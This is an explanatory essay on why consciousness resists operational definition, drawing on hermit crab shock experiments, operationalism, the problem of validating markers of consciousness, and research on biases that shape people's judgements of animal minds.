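# Why consciousness is hard to define operationally, and how observers' intuitions bias judgements of animal minds

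## What would it mean to define consciousness operationally?

Animal consciousness is the capacity of animals other than humans to have subjective experience. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and welfare scientists study it, partly because so much of how people ought to treat animals depends on it. An experience is private to whoever has it, so researchers in all these fields have to substitute something observable. An *operational definition* makes this substitution explicit by defining a concept by the procedure used to detect or measure it.

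Hermit crabs (*Pagurus bernhardus*) live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which researchers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one, the shocks started weak and grew stronger every two seconds, and most of the crabs eventually got out. Crabs in a kind of shell that the species prefers left at an average of 17.7 volts, while those in a less preferred kind left at 14.99 volts. In another experiment, 95% of crabs left when the water had no added odour, 80% when it had an odour unconnected with predators, and 41% when it had a predator's odour.

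Appel and Elwood (2009) report in *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event* that some crabs groomed the abdomen, where they had been shocked, or moved away from the shell, though most went back. Crabs that had stayed in their shells through a series of weaker shocks approached a new shell sooner, probed it less and were more likely to move in. Similar changes appeared even when the new shell was offered a day later.

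An operational definition would state what an observer must see before saying that the crab felt something. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, proposed that observers may infer pain when an animal trades off its response to a damaging stimulus against its other needs, remembers the experience and avoids the situation in future. The trade-off is meant to rule out a reflex, an automatic response that is the same whatever else the animal needs. The evidence on that point is good, and a finding reported in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* strengthens it. The type of shell affected the voltage at which crabs left but not the voltage at which they first flinched, so the flinch looks like a reflex but the leaving does not.

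But showing that the behaviour isn't a reflex doesn't show that the crab felt anything. A process that weighed the strength of the shock against the value of the shell, and made the crab leave once the shock outweighed the shell, would produce the same results whether or not anything hurt. Elwood argues on evolutionary grounds that the neural circuits for pain use resources, so pain should bring some benefit, such as a lasting change in priorities. This is a reason to expect such behaviour from an animal in pain, but not *only* from an animal in pain, and Elwood concludes that the trade-offs are "consistent with the idea of pain but do not prove pain".

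### What the word covers

Consciousness is hard to define partly because the word has several meanings. *Growing Confidence and Remaining Uncertainty About Animal Consciousness* (Irwin, 2024) puts the number of published definitions in the hundreds, and *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block called it a "mongrel concept" in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), where he was trying to stop people from switching between its meanings in the middle of an argument.

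In one sense, a conscious animal is simply one that is awake. People also call an animal conscious *of* a thing when it detects the thing and responds to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, neither use is controversial for most animals. The controversial sense is the one Nagel (1974) described in *What is it like to be a bat?*, where an organism has conscious experience if "there is something it is like to be that organism". Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and many people who study animals mean this when they use "consciousness" without qualification. *Sentience* usually has a narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that had visual experience but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Some writers, however, use "sentience" for experience of any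 kind, so two papers can disagree about whether crabs are sentient only because they define the word differently.

Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, which concerns what an animal can do with information. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes the definition that a state is access conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and of speech. The speech condition has to be dropped for animals, because none would meet it. *Self-awareness* covers several abilities, ranging from a sense of one's own body to awareness of one's own mental states to the story a person tells about their life. *Intelligence* is what an animal can learn, solve or do, whether or not it has conscious experience.

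In an adult human these mostly occur together, but in the crab they do not. In an example from *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, someone at the cinema experiences the film, can draw on information about the plot and the audience, and knows that they are sitting in a cinema.

| Sense | What an observer would look for | The shocked crab |
|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | Signs of being awake rather than asleep | Meets it |
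| Responsiveness | Reactions to things in or around the body | Meets it: the crab flinches |
| Intelligence | Learning, problem-solving | Some: a shock alters its choices a day later |
| Access | Information that bears on reasoning and action | In part: shock, shell quality and odour all bear on whether it leaves, but the experiments did not test reasoning |
| Self-awareness | Depends on the kind | Grooming the abdomen hints at bodily awareness, at most |
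| Sentience | No agreed sign | Open |
| Consciousness (experience) | No agreed sign | Open |

A test of wakefulness could also miss an animal that is having experiences. If dogs have experiences in dreams, a dreaming dog would fail the test.

Chalmers (1997) argues in *Availability* that access and experience are conceptually distinct, since anybody can imagine either without the other. Evidence of access can still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to fever, which is evidence of influenza even though people can have either without the other. But the comparison is limited, because doctors learned how often fever accompanies influenza by identifying influenza in other ways.

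*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports an objection from experimental researchers that Block's distinction splits one graded phenomenon with many components into two entities, one of them unmeasurable by definition. If they are right, some of the mystery comes from the vocabulary. But the argument is conceptual, with no experimental result behind it. Even if we replace the two kinds with a profile of many features, somebody still has to decide which features matter for whether the crab feels pain.

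### Bridgman's operations

Operational definition came out of physics. In 1927 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces this view partly to a problem in his own experiments. He had built apparatus that reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so it was unclear what a figure for the pressure meant. The entry also traces the view to Einstein, who had shown that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to judge it.

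Bridgman's main example was length. A surveyor can measure the distance to a goalpost 100 metres away by laying a rule along the ground, but astronomers have to work out the distance to a star through a long chain of other procedures and inferences. Bridgman held that, strictly, different operations define different concepts. He allowed two procedures to share a name if they gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he considered this a practical convenience, not proof that they measured the same thing.

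*Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* observes that psychologists embraced the idea far more enthusiastically than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed to control for it, and any laboratory with a clock could repeat his procedure and get rats that were equally hungry by the same standard. Such definitions appealed to psychologists because they made results public and ensured that people who disagreed about those results were disagreeing about the same thing.

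Stanley Smith Stevens, another Harvard psychologist, went further and declared that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". By this definition the crab experiences, because it reacts differently to shocks in a good shell and in a poor one. But the definition settles the question too easily. As Nagel objected to all accounts of this type, the same description could fit "robots or automata that behaved like people though they experienced nothing".

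The standard objection to strict operationalism, put best by the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that if every new procedure defines a new concept, concepts multiply without end and science never arrives at a unified account of anything. In the crab experiments, for example, predator odour greatly reduced the share of crabs that left their shells but made no difference to the voltage at which crabs left. The odour therefore made crabs more reluctant to leave by the first measure but not by the second. A strict operationalist would treat these as two separate concepts and have nothing to explain, while anyone who thinks both procedures measure reluctance has to look for the reason they disagree. A likely reason is that crabs still in their shells when the shocks stopped at 25 volts have no leaving voltage, so the most reluctant animals drop out of that comparison. The second approach is plainly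 more useful, and it depends on "reluctance" meaning more than either procedure.

Later psychologists mostly settled for a weaker kind of operational definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, on which they treated these definitions as provisional tools. Such a definition states which observations a researcher will take as signs of a phenomenon for now, and allows that they may turn out to be the wrong ones. Bridgman himself came to dislike what psychologists had made of his idea. They valued operations for being public, whereas he thought the checking and judging in science were "as private as my toothache".

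### Reliability and validity

If a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures the concept well, because the concept is whatever the procedure measures. The question makes sense only once the concept has a meaning independent of the procedure, and it then becomes two questions.

A thermometer is *reliable* if it gives the same reading when the same person, or someone else, measures the same temperature again. It is *valid* if its reading tracks temperature rather than something else. A thermometer stuck at 37 is reliable but not valid, because it reads 37 whatever the temperature is. Agreement between instruments does not guarantee validity either. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly that both read 37, which is a meaningless coincidence unless some concept relates the two measurements.

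Checking validity is harder where no trusted instrument works. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a scale on the amount of shrinkage. Converted to Fahrenheit, his reading for his air-furnace was 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell had no better thermometer, but he could tell that figures on this scale were wrong by comparing them with what people already knew about fire. Every practical chemist knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and neither the extra fuel nor the extra draught could account for a melting point as high as Wedgwood's.

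Shell-leaving appears to be a reliable measure. In a second experiment, which used repeated shocks of a fixed strength, crabs were again more likely to abandon less preferred shells. It also looks valid as a measure of how much a crab will give up to escape a shock. But we have no independent way to check whether it shows that the shock hurts. Daniell's measurement of silver's melting point provided that kind of check for Wedgwood's clay pyrometer.

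### How the problem arose for animals

Charles Darwin wanted to show that human and animal minds are continuous. He relied heavily on stories from correspondents, although he also ran experiments on how earthworms handle leaves. His protégé George Romanes turned this approach into a method. Romanes wrote in *Animal Intelligence* (1882) that we know our own thoughts directly, but know every other mind only through "ambassadors", the activities of the body. So he started from his own mind and the actions it prompted, and inferred by analogy the mental states behind similar actions in other organisms.

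Romanes recognised that purposeful-looking movement does not prove feeling, since a man with a broken back draws his feet away from a pinch he cannot feel. He therefore proposed as his criterion whether an organism learns to make new adjustments, or modify old ones, from its own experience. The shocked crab, which chose differently a day later, would seem to meet this criterion. Romanes admitted that the criterion could err in both directions and that the analogy with human minds is weaker for insects than for animals closer to us, but he kept it because he saw no alternative. He replied to sceptics that their doubts would apply equally to the minds of other people.

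Romanes's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He had planned to accept reports only from observers known to be competent, but the most remarkable stories came from unknown people, and he feared that excluding them would make him set the upper limit of each species' intelligence too low. He instead checked the stories for corroboration and possible errors. Even so, looking for the most remarkable stories tends to favour observers who interpret animal behaviour generously. In 1894, Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, against crediting an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain the act.

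Watson (1913) went much further in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, the founding statement of behaviourism, arguing that psychology "must discard all reference to consciousness". He complained that when someone failed to reproduce a finding from introspection, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a chemist would have blamed the apparatus. Watson had once found criteria like Romanes's persuasive, but he now held that one could assume consciousness present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom without affecting the study of behaviour.

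He has a point about the crab, since the figures of 17.7 and 14.99 volts are the same whether or not the crab is conscious. But he can ignore the question safely only if consciousness does nothing to explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if consciousness explains some of what animals do, then behaviour can be evidence for it in the ordinary way, because consciousness would be the best explanation of what we see.

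Scientists returned slowly to the subject of animal minds. In the 1970s Donald Griffin, known for proving that bats use echolocation, called for renewed study of the subject and was heavily criticised. A science of human consciousness took shape from the 1990s. Much of it relied on experiments with macaque monkeys, which makes little sense unless macaques are conscious. Lawmakers then wanted to know which animals a law on sentience should cover. The long doubt about animal consciousness was fairly local, since Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions, and many indigenous ones, have taken the experience of animals for granted.

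Three terms from these disputes recur in the modern literature. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human characteristics to an animal, and is an error only if the animal lacks them. *Anthropodenial*, a term de Waal coined in *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), means refusing to credit an animal with characteristics it shares with humans. *Anthropocentrism* means using the human case as the standard for recognising or ranking other minds. Watson attacked it when he objected to human consciousness as the "center of reference" for all behaviour.

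De Waal's example of anthropomorphism is a person who sees a rhesus monkey grin and thinks it is delighted. Primatologists know from many hours of watching that rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when intimidated. More observation could correct the person's mistake, because it was about when monkeys grin. But these observations don't show whether the intimidated monkey also feels afraid, and until someone can answer that question, nobody can say who is guilty of anthropomorphism and who of anthropodenial.

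## Why can a measure of consciousness not be checked against consciousness itself?

Researchers can check a quick influenza test against a slower laboratory method that they already trust to show who has influenza and who doesn't. Suppose the quick test is positive for 90 out of 100 people with the virus and 5 out of 100 people without it. It then misses 10% of infections, and its false-positive rate, the share of uninfected people who test positive, is 5%. A doctor needs both figures to judge how strongly a positive result suggests infection.

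Nobody can do the same for a *marker* of consciousness, an observable feature that researchers take to raise the probability that a creature is conscious. Browning and Veit (2020) explain in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* that to validate a marker, researchers would have to show that conscious creatures have it and nonconscious ones lack it. Adult humans can serve as the conscious group. But to identify creatures for the nonconscious group, researchers would already need a marker they had reason to trust.

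| | Known to be conscious | Known to be nonconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Marker present | Adult humans who show the marker | False positives: no cases to count |
| Marker absent | Adult humans who don't show it | Correct negatives: no cases to count |

Nobody can estimate a marker's false-positive rate, because nothing is known to be nonconscious. The cases known to be conscious are also a poor sample, since almost all of them are human.

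The strength of a marker as evidence of consciousness depends heavily on how common it is among nonconscious creatures, which is unknown. Suppose an observer thinks a hermit crab is as likely as not to be conscious, then learns that it trades off electric shocks against the quality of its shell. Suppose also that 90% of conscious creatures make such trade-offs. The observer should multiply the odds that the crab is conscious by the frequency of such trade-offs among conscious creatures, divided by their frequency among nonconscious ones. If 1% of nonconscious creatures make them, the probability that the crab is conscious rises from 50% to about 99%. If 30% do, it rises to 75%, and if 90% do, it stays at 50%. No experiment on the crab can establish which figure is right. The observer has to guess, and someone who already doubts that crabs feel anything will probably choose a high figure.

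This may be partly why researchers can read the same literature and disagree so completely. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) notes that some papers in prominent journals treat the question of whether insects are conscious as resolved, while others hold that we know nothing about it. Mazor warns in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* that when claims about other beings' experience are untestable and matter morally, researchers risk producing theories that reaffirm existing social practices.

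### Candidates for the empty column

Testing markers of consciousness on stones, the usual example of nonconscious things, wouldn't separate the good markers from the bad ones. No stone would pass any test that anyone has proposed for animals, so every marker would have a false-positive rate of zero.

Bacteria are more useful as a presumed nonconscious case because they do some of what animals do. Browning and Veit point out that bacteria move away from acid, and conclude that avoiding harmful things is not enough to show consciousness. They treat bacteria as nonconscious on general grounds, not because a test has shown that bacteria feel nothing. This argument works against simple markers like avoidance, but not against the hermit crab's trade-offs, because no organism that nearly everyone considers nonconscious behaves much like a hermit crab.

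Browning and Veit suggest that a nonconscious machine could make the same trade-offs as an animal if a programmer gave it a set of weighted values. But such a machine doesn't show how often *evolved* animals make trade-offs without feeling anything, and Browning and Veit allow that these animals may never do so.

People have also misjudged who is conscious. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, cites patients who make no outward response after a brain injury but turn out to be conscious. An observer who relied on behaviour would have judged these patients clearly unconscious.

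### Comparing a person with themselves

Researchers who study humans cannot directly observe another person's consciousness, so they compare what happens in a person who is aware of something with what happens in the same person without that awareness. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) describes the usual design, in which experimenters make a stimulus ambiguous or invisible and contrast the brain activity that goes with conscious and unconscious perception. They normally use participants' reports to tell the two apart.

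In *masking*, experimenters show a picture of a face very briefly, with a geometric pattern immediately before and after it. Participants don't consciously detect the face, but it can still influence what they do next, so their brains must have processed it to some extent. Experimenters can vary the task to find out which kinds of processing people can do without awareness.

Experimenters can also ask participants how confident they are in each answer. Someone who claims to be guessing but gets most of the answers right presumably knows something without being aware of it. Pradhan (2025), in *On the measurability of consciousness*, lists two related methods. Participants can rate how clearly they saw something, or they can bet on their answers, on the theory that people won't bet much on what feels like a guess.

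In *binocular rivalry*, each eye receives a different picture. The brain can't combine the two into one scene, so the person sees first one and then the other. Because the experience changes while the stimulus stays the same, researchers scan the brain during these switches to look for *neural correlates of consciousness*, the structures or pathways whose activity goes with conscious perception.

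People with *blindsight*, a condition caused by brain damage, respond correctly to things they say they can't see. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* (2023) traces the empirical study of consciousness partly to these patients and to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Both groups categorized stimuli correctly while repeatedly denying any experience of them.

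The amygdala is a brain region that helps control defensive responses. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, reports that threats people don't consciously perceive still activate it and set off bodily responses. The people report no fear, and in later studies healthy participants reported no emotional feeling even when experimenters pressed them. Threats have similar effects in blindsight patients. Since at least part of a defensive reaction can occur in humans without the feeling that usually goes with it, a monkey's defensive reaction is weaker evidence of fear than it looks.

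The same experiments produce candidate markers of consciousness. If people can do something only when they are aware of the stimulus, researchers may treat the same ability in an animal as a sign of consciousness. Trace conditioning, in which a learner must connect two events separated by a gap in time, became a candidate in this way.

### How far to trust a report

Almost all of this work depends on what people say about their own experience. LeDoux calls verbal report the "gold standard" for assessing consciousness in humans because people can report their conscious states, in words or by other means, while their nonconscious states show only in nonverbal responses. An animal has only nonverbal responses for both, so its behaviour alone gives no easy way to tell conscious states from nonconscious ones. In the nineteenth century, the neurologist David Ferrier lamented that the monkeys whose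 perception he studied could not tell him what they perceived.

We also assume that other people are conscious. LeDoux defends this assumption by arguing that human brains, except in cases of congenital brain disorder, share the same basic structures and capacities, so anyone who knows that they are conscious can be fairly confident that other people are too.

Even so, reports can be wrong. Browning and Veit note that people may misdescribe their experience, unknowingly invent it, forget it, or be unable to report it. In other experiments, people say they are conscious of things outside the focus of their attention but can't identify the details. They may have experienced less than they think, or they may have experienced the details but forgotten them before they could describe them. Browning and Veit quote the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine's point that nobody can tell when a report is mistaken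 without some other way of knowing what the person experienced. In LeDoux's model, the brain uses different circuits for experience and for verbal report, so the two won't always match.

Confidence ratings and bets can't be checked against consciousness itself either. A participant who claims to be guessing may have seen nothing, or may have glimpsed something faintly and be cautious about saying so. Bets depend partly on how much the participant minds losing. Researchers can compare these measures with one another, but each is still the participant's judgement about their own mind.

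These errors affect which markers of consciousness researchers choose for animals. Suppose participants briefly saw the masked faces and then forgot them. Researchers would wrongly conclude that people can do certain tasks without consciousness, and would then reject those tasks even though they were good markers.

### Unconscious and nonconscious

Browning and Veit argue that even if the reports were accurate, a deeper problem would remain. It concerns the difference between *unconscious* and *nonconscious* processing, terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Unconscious processing happens in a conscious creature, outside its awareness, while nonconscious processing happens in something that has no consciousness at all. The processing of a masked face is unconscious, because the person looking at the screen is conscious throughout but unaware of the face.

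A masking experiment can show what a human brain fails to do with a stimulus when the person is unaware of it, but not whether a creature that had never been aware of anything could do the same task. To conclude that it couldn't, researchers have to assume that unconscious processing in a conscious creature has the same limits as processing in a nonconscious one, and Browning and Veit argue that nobody has justified this assumption.

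They compare it to looking for the signs of life by examining living and dead organisms. Dead organisms are usually decomposing and living ones aren't, so someone might conclude that anything that doesn't decompose is alive, including rocks. The mistake is to treat dead organisms, which used to be alive, as a good sample of everything that isn't alive. The unconscious processes of a conscious person may be an equally poor sample of what goes on in nonconscious creatures.

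Browning and Veit give two reasons to think that the limits differ. One is that a task might require consciousness in humans only because of how humans evolved or develop. They borrow an example from the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, in which innate, unconscious processes control how a young animal looks for food. As the animal grows up and learns about different foods, a conscious process takes over. If the original mechanism then disappears, an adult that isn't aware of the food will fail at something it once did without awareness. An experimenter who tested only adults would conclude that the task requires consciousness. But other species may have kept the older unconscious mechanisms or evolved new ones, in which case using the task as a marker would lead us to count animals that feel nothing as conscious.

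The other reason leads to the opposite error, which is to dismiss complicated behaviour as evidence of consciousness because humans can sometimes do it unconsciously. People often drive home and then realise they remember nothing of the drive. Doctors have also reported people driving, shopping, cooking or holding conversations while asleep after taking sleeping medication. But these drivers learned to drive while conscious, and perhaps could not have learned any other way. If so, a creature that had never been conscious couldn't drive, and driving would be good evidence of consciousness.

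Browning and Veit go a little too far in calling the assumption "likely to be incorrect". Both of their reasons describe things that could happen, and showing that either does happen would require a creature already known to be nonconscious. They do show that the assumption needs support that experiments on conscious people can't provide. They also point out that almost all current markers rely on this assumption. If it is false, the markers could all be wrong together, so agreement between several of them adds little.

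### From humans to other species

Even if researchers solved this problem too, and had a marker that reliably separated conscious from nonconscious processing in humans, they would still need a reason to think it worked in other species. Browning and Veit call this the *extrapolation problem*. It also arises, to a lesser degree, between one person and another.

Researchers apply human markers of consciousness to animals because animals' brains and bodies work in similar ways to ours, and they share ancestors with us. The neuroscientist Gregory Berns, who scans the brains of dogs, suspects that dogs have experiences analogous to ours when analogous parts of their brains are active. Browning and Veit consider this kind of inference fairly safe for animals closely related to humans, and less safe for more distant relatives. They think none of the current human markers would be justified for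 machines, which share neither our biology nor our ancestry.

Browning and Veit think humans and other animals probably owe their consciousness to the same evolutionary pressures, which acted long before their lineages split. This argument from shared ancestry supports using human markers of consciousness on animals only if consciousness is that old, and people disagree about its age. Browning and Veit also mention that consciousness may have evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, and in arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. In that case, a crab's consciousness, if it has any, might depend on different mechanisms from ours and show itself through different signs.

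Similarity in anatomy raises the same difficulty. Some researchers think feeling pain requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Fish don't have one, so on this view they don't feel pain. But the studies that link the neocortex to experience were done on animals that have one. They can show how mammals produce experience, but not that this is the only way to produce it.

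Even if researchers found one structure in every conscious animal, the sample would still effectively be small, because all the consciousness we know of comes from related life on a single planet. Browning and Veit call this an "n = 1" problem and compare it to the evolution of eyes. Biologists used to think that eyes had evolved many times independently, until they found that very different eyes depend on the same ancient gene, PAX6. Cases of consciousness that look independent could also share an origin, and a feature common to all of them might be an accident of that origin rather than something consciousness requires.

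Because of difficulties like these, the philosopher Matthias Michel concludes that we should stay agnostic about whether fish feel pain, and that evidence may never settle it. Browning and Veit think Michel underestimates the methods available to biologists, and they hope that lines of evidence resting on different assumptions can make up for one another's weaknesses. Even so, when Veit and Browning (2026) reissued the essay in October, they wrote that detecting and measuring consciousness was still one of the field's biggest methodological challenges.

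### Experience or information processing?

We have assumed so far that the human experiments separate experience from everything else the brain does. In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (*Neuron*, May 2026), Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argue that most of them don't.

Lau's institute explains the argument in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious*. When someone consciously sees a picture, the brain also processes it thoroughly, for example by identifying what kind of thing it shows. When an experimenter makes the picture invisible, the experience disappears, but often much of this processing does too. The researchers apply this criticism to masking, to binocular rivalry and to experiments with stimuli so faint that people only sometimes detect them. In each case, brain scans may show a clear difference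 between someone who saw the picture and someone who didn't, but that difference could reflect the experience itself or only the extra processing.

This affects judgements about animals because scientists apply the resulting markers to them. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, most strong claims about consciousness in animals, fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI rest on markers that track "the general capacity for information processing". An animal that processes information well would show such a marker whether or not it felt anything. The researchers don't argue that animals lack experience and, according to the AlphaGalileo release, don't try to decide which creatures are conscious.

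They recommend paying more attention to blindsight and to *hemispatial neglect*, in which brain damage leaves people unaware of things on one side of space. In these conditions, experience can disappear while much of the processing survives. For example, a patient might be able to tell equally well which way a spot is moving in two parts of the visual field, but report seeing it in only one. Since the patient performs equally well in both, a difference in brain activity between the two cases is more likely to be related to experience.

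This comparison would be better controlled than masking, but it has limits. The surviving processing is only "relatively intact", according to the release, so some confusion between experience and processing may remain. The researchers still depend on patients' reports. And because a blindsight patient is a conscious person, even a perfect experiment would only compare conscious with unconscious processing. It would not show what a nonconscious creature could do.

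Another difficulty is that experience may itself be some kind of information processing. If so, researchers who matched all the processing between the two conditions would also remove the experience they were trying to find.

### When every ability counts as intelligence

In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. Their case relies partly on a sharp distinction between consciousness and intelligence. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects to how they draw it. He quotes them as defining intelligence broadly enough to cover "doing, or performing functions", which includes every ability that a cognitive scientist could measure. If an AI had an ability that closely resembled consciousness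 in humans, it would count only as further evidence of intelligence. Fleming argues that this rules out consciousness in AI by argument, before anyone does an experiment.

The exchange is about AI, but the definition would have the same effect on animals. A crab is performing a function when it weighs escaping a shock against keeping its shell, or when it remembers the shock a day later. If performing a function can only be evidence of intelligence, then nothing an animal does can be evidence that it is conscious. The same would apply to humans, because saying "I saw a face" is also performing a function, and research on human consciousness depends on treating such statements as evidence of experience.

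Seth, Block and Tononi can answer Fleming's objection in two ways. They can say that an ability may belong to intelligence and still be *evidence* of consciousness, as fever is of influenza. The objection works only against someone who denies this. They can also appeal to biology, since their other arguments concern whether computation is enough for consciousness and whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. An anatomist could check a crab for whatever biological features they think consciousness requires. But to link those features to consciousness, researchers would have to study creatures whose experience they could detect in some other way, which in practice means people who report it. Anyone who refused to count anything people do as evidence of consciousness would therefore also lose the evidence linking those features to it.

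Fleming prefers to study particular functions that experiments on humans have linked to consciousness. These include *global availability*, where many different processes in the brain can use the same information, and *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. These functions differ from intelligence in the everyday sense of solving problems and making decisions, and researchers can measure their effects. Researchers can then test whether the functions depend on the details of biology.

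Fleming also doubts that much will be left to explain once scientists understand these functions. In the nineteenth century, people speculated that living things contained a vital spark, or *élan vital*, but the idea became unnecessary as biologists gradually explained what living things do. In the post, on the blog *The Elusive Self*, Fleming suggests that the idea of a consciousness separate from behaviour and function may become unnecessary too. If so, there would be nothing hidden to check a marker against, and the measurement problem would largely disappear.

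The comparison with the vital spark is weaker than it looks. People proposed the spark to explain things anyone could observe, such as growth and reproduction, so it became unnecessary once those were explained another way. People know about pain from feeling it, not from needing a theory of why they pull their hands away from fires, and explaining the hand's movement doesn't obviously explain the feeling.

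Fleming's list of functions also comes from experiments that contrast conscious with unconscious processing in humans. Suppose a crab makes information globally available but has no metacognition. Whether it could feel a shock would depend on which of those functions matters for feeling. The human experiments can't show which one matters in a crab without the assumption that Browning and Veit question.

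## What leads people to see a mind in one animal and not in another?

If one person thinks that crabs feel pain and another thinks they don't, one of them is wrong, but nobody knows which. We can still find bias in such judgements if they change with something that has no bearing on whether crabs feel pain. In the same way, we could tell that a bathroom scale was faulty, even without a known weight to put on it, if its reading changed when someone switched on a light.

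Researchers can check judgements about animal minds for errors or bias in three ways. First, they can compare a judgement with the person's own criteria. Suppose someone says that any animal that guards its wounds and learns to avoid injury can suffer, agrees that pigs and dogs both do these things, and then says that only dogs can suffer. These views contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong, whether or not pigs can suffer. Second, researchers can change something that has no bearing on the animal's mind, such as what a farmer plans to do with it, and see whether the judgement changes. Third, they can ask about a related matter that has a known answer, such as which facts about pigs the person read a few minutes ago, and see whether the errors mostly go in one direction.

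None of these methods reveals the right answer. If people rate a cow's mind lower after reading that it is going to slaughter, at least one of their ratings is wrong, but it could be the higher one. Someone who firmly believed that no animal can feel might pass all three tests and still be wrong about all of them.

### Similarity to humans

People attribute more human characteristics to animals they see as more similar to humans. Williams, Brosnan and Clay, in *Anthropomorphism in Comparative Affective Science*, cite a 1993 study in which primates rated high on both perceived similarity and human characteristics, while invertebrates rated low on both. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, looked for the same pattern across a much wider range of life. They showed online volunteers photographs of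 52 species (a human, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus) and analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults.

Each volunteer saw 22 pairs of unlabelled photographs and chose one organism from each pair. A group of 1,134 chose the one that completed the sentence "I feel like I'm better able to understand the feelings or the emotions of". The other 1,213 chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death. A species' score was the share of its appearances in which people chose it.

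The empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell with increasing *divergence time*, the time since a species' lineage split from ours. On average, they levelled off at about 611 million years (95% confidence interval 518 to 703 million), close to when our lineage split from that of the jawless lampreys.

This decline doesn't by itself show bias, because relatedness gives us some reason to expect another animal's mind to resemble ours. The question was also about understanding an organism's feelings, not whether it has any. Someone could be certain that cuttlefish have feelings and still find a gorilla's easier to understand.

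The volunteers seem, though, to have responded more to appearance than to relatedness. Sea squirts and the group that includes starfish are more closely related to us than insects are, but they scored among the lowest of the animals whose ancestors had a left and a right side. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people connect less with a creature when they can't make out a head or tell its front from its back. A body's outline is weak evidence about a mind, but it has some relevance because an animal with a head usually has a brain in it.

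The scores for saving a life closely followed the empathy scores (a correlation of 0.87), with some odd exceptions. The oak scored much higher than the other plants, and the tick scored much lower than its relatives. How much people want to save something is therefore a poor guide to how much of a mind they see in it.

Speed of movement is a clearer test. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, suspected that people see minds most readily in things that move at a human pace. They asked 240 students and passers-by to mark on one line how fast each thing moves and on another how much it seems to have a mind. The 22 things ranged from humans, wolves and houseflies to sunflowers and rocks, and each person judged 10 or 11 of them.

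The further something's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. Rocks and plants probably account for some of this, because they hardly move and few people think they have minds. Among things with brains, a curve that peaked at intermediate speeds explained 37% of the variation in average mind ratings, while a straight line explained 6%. Brain weight explained about 5%. But hummingbirds and sloths differ from dogs and horses in much more than speed, so some other difference could explain the pattern.

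The researchers therefore varied speed on its own. They showed 63 students nine films of robots, plastic figures and moving shapes, three in slow motion, three at roughly the tempo of human walking and three sped up. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each thing seemed. They saw more of a mind in things that moved at a human tempo, and film speed accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings once differences between the students were set aside. The same bias appeared in another experiment, in which the researchers changed only the speed of animated people in the background to make a purple blob seem faster or slower by comparison.

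Playing a film faster doesn't change the mind of anything in it, so this is good evidence of bias, though the bias may not be specific to minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed participants videos of people walking slowly, quickly or at an average speed. Participants judged those walking at average speed more favourably in general. People may like things that move at a normal pace, and rate their minds more highly as a result. The walkers were all human, however, so this explanation remains a guess for animals.

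### Attachment and appetite

*Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reviews research finding that people attribute more intentions to pets when other people don't meet their need for company. This seems to be bias, because an owner's loneliness is not evidence about the pet's mind. But lonely owners may also watch their pets more closely and notice things that others miss. Attachment brings both knowledge and bias, and it is hard to study them separately.

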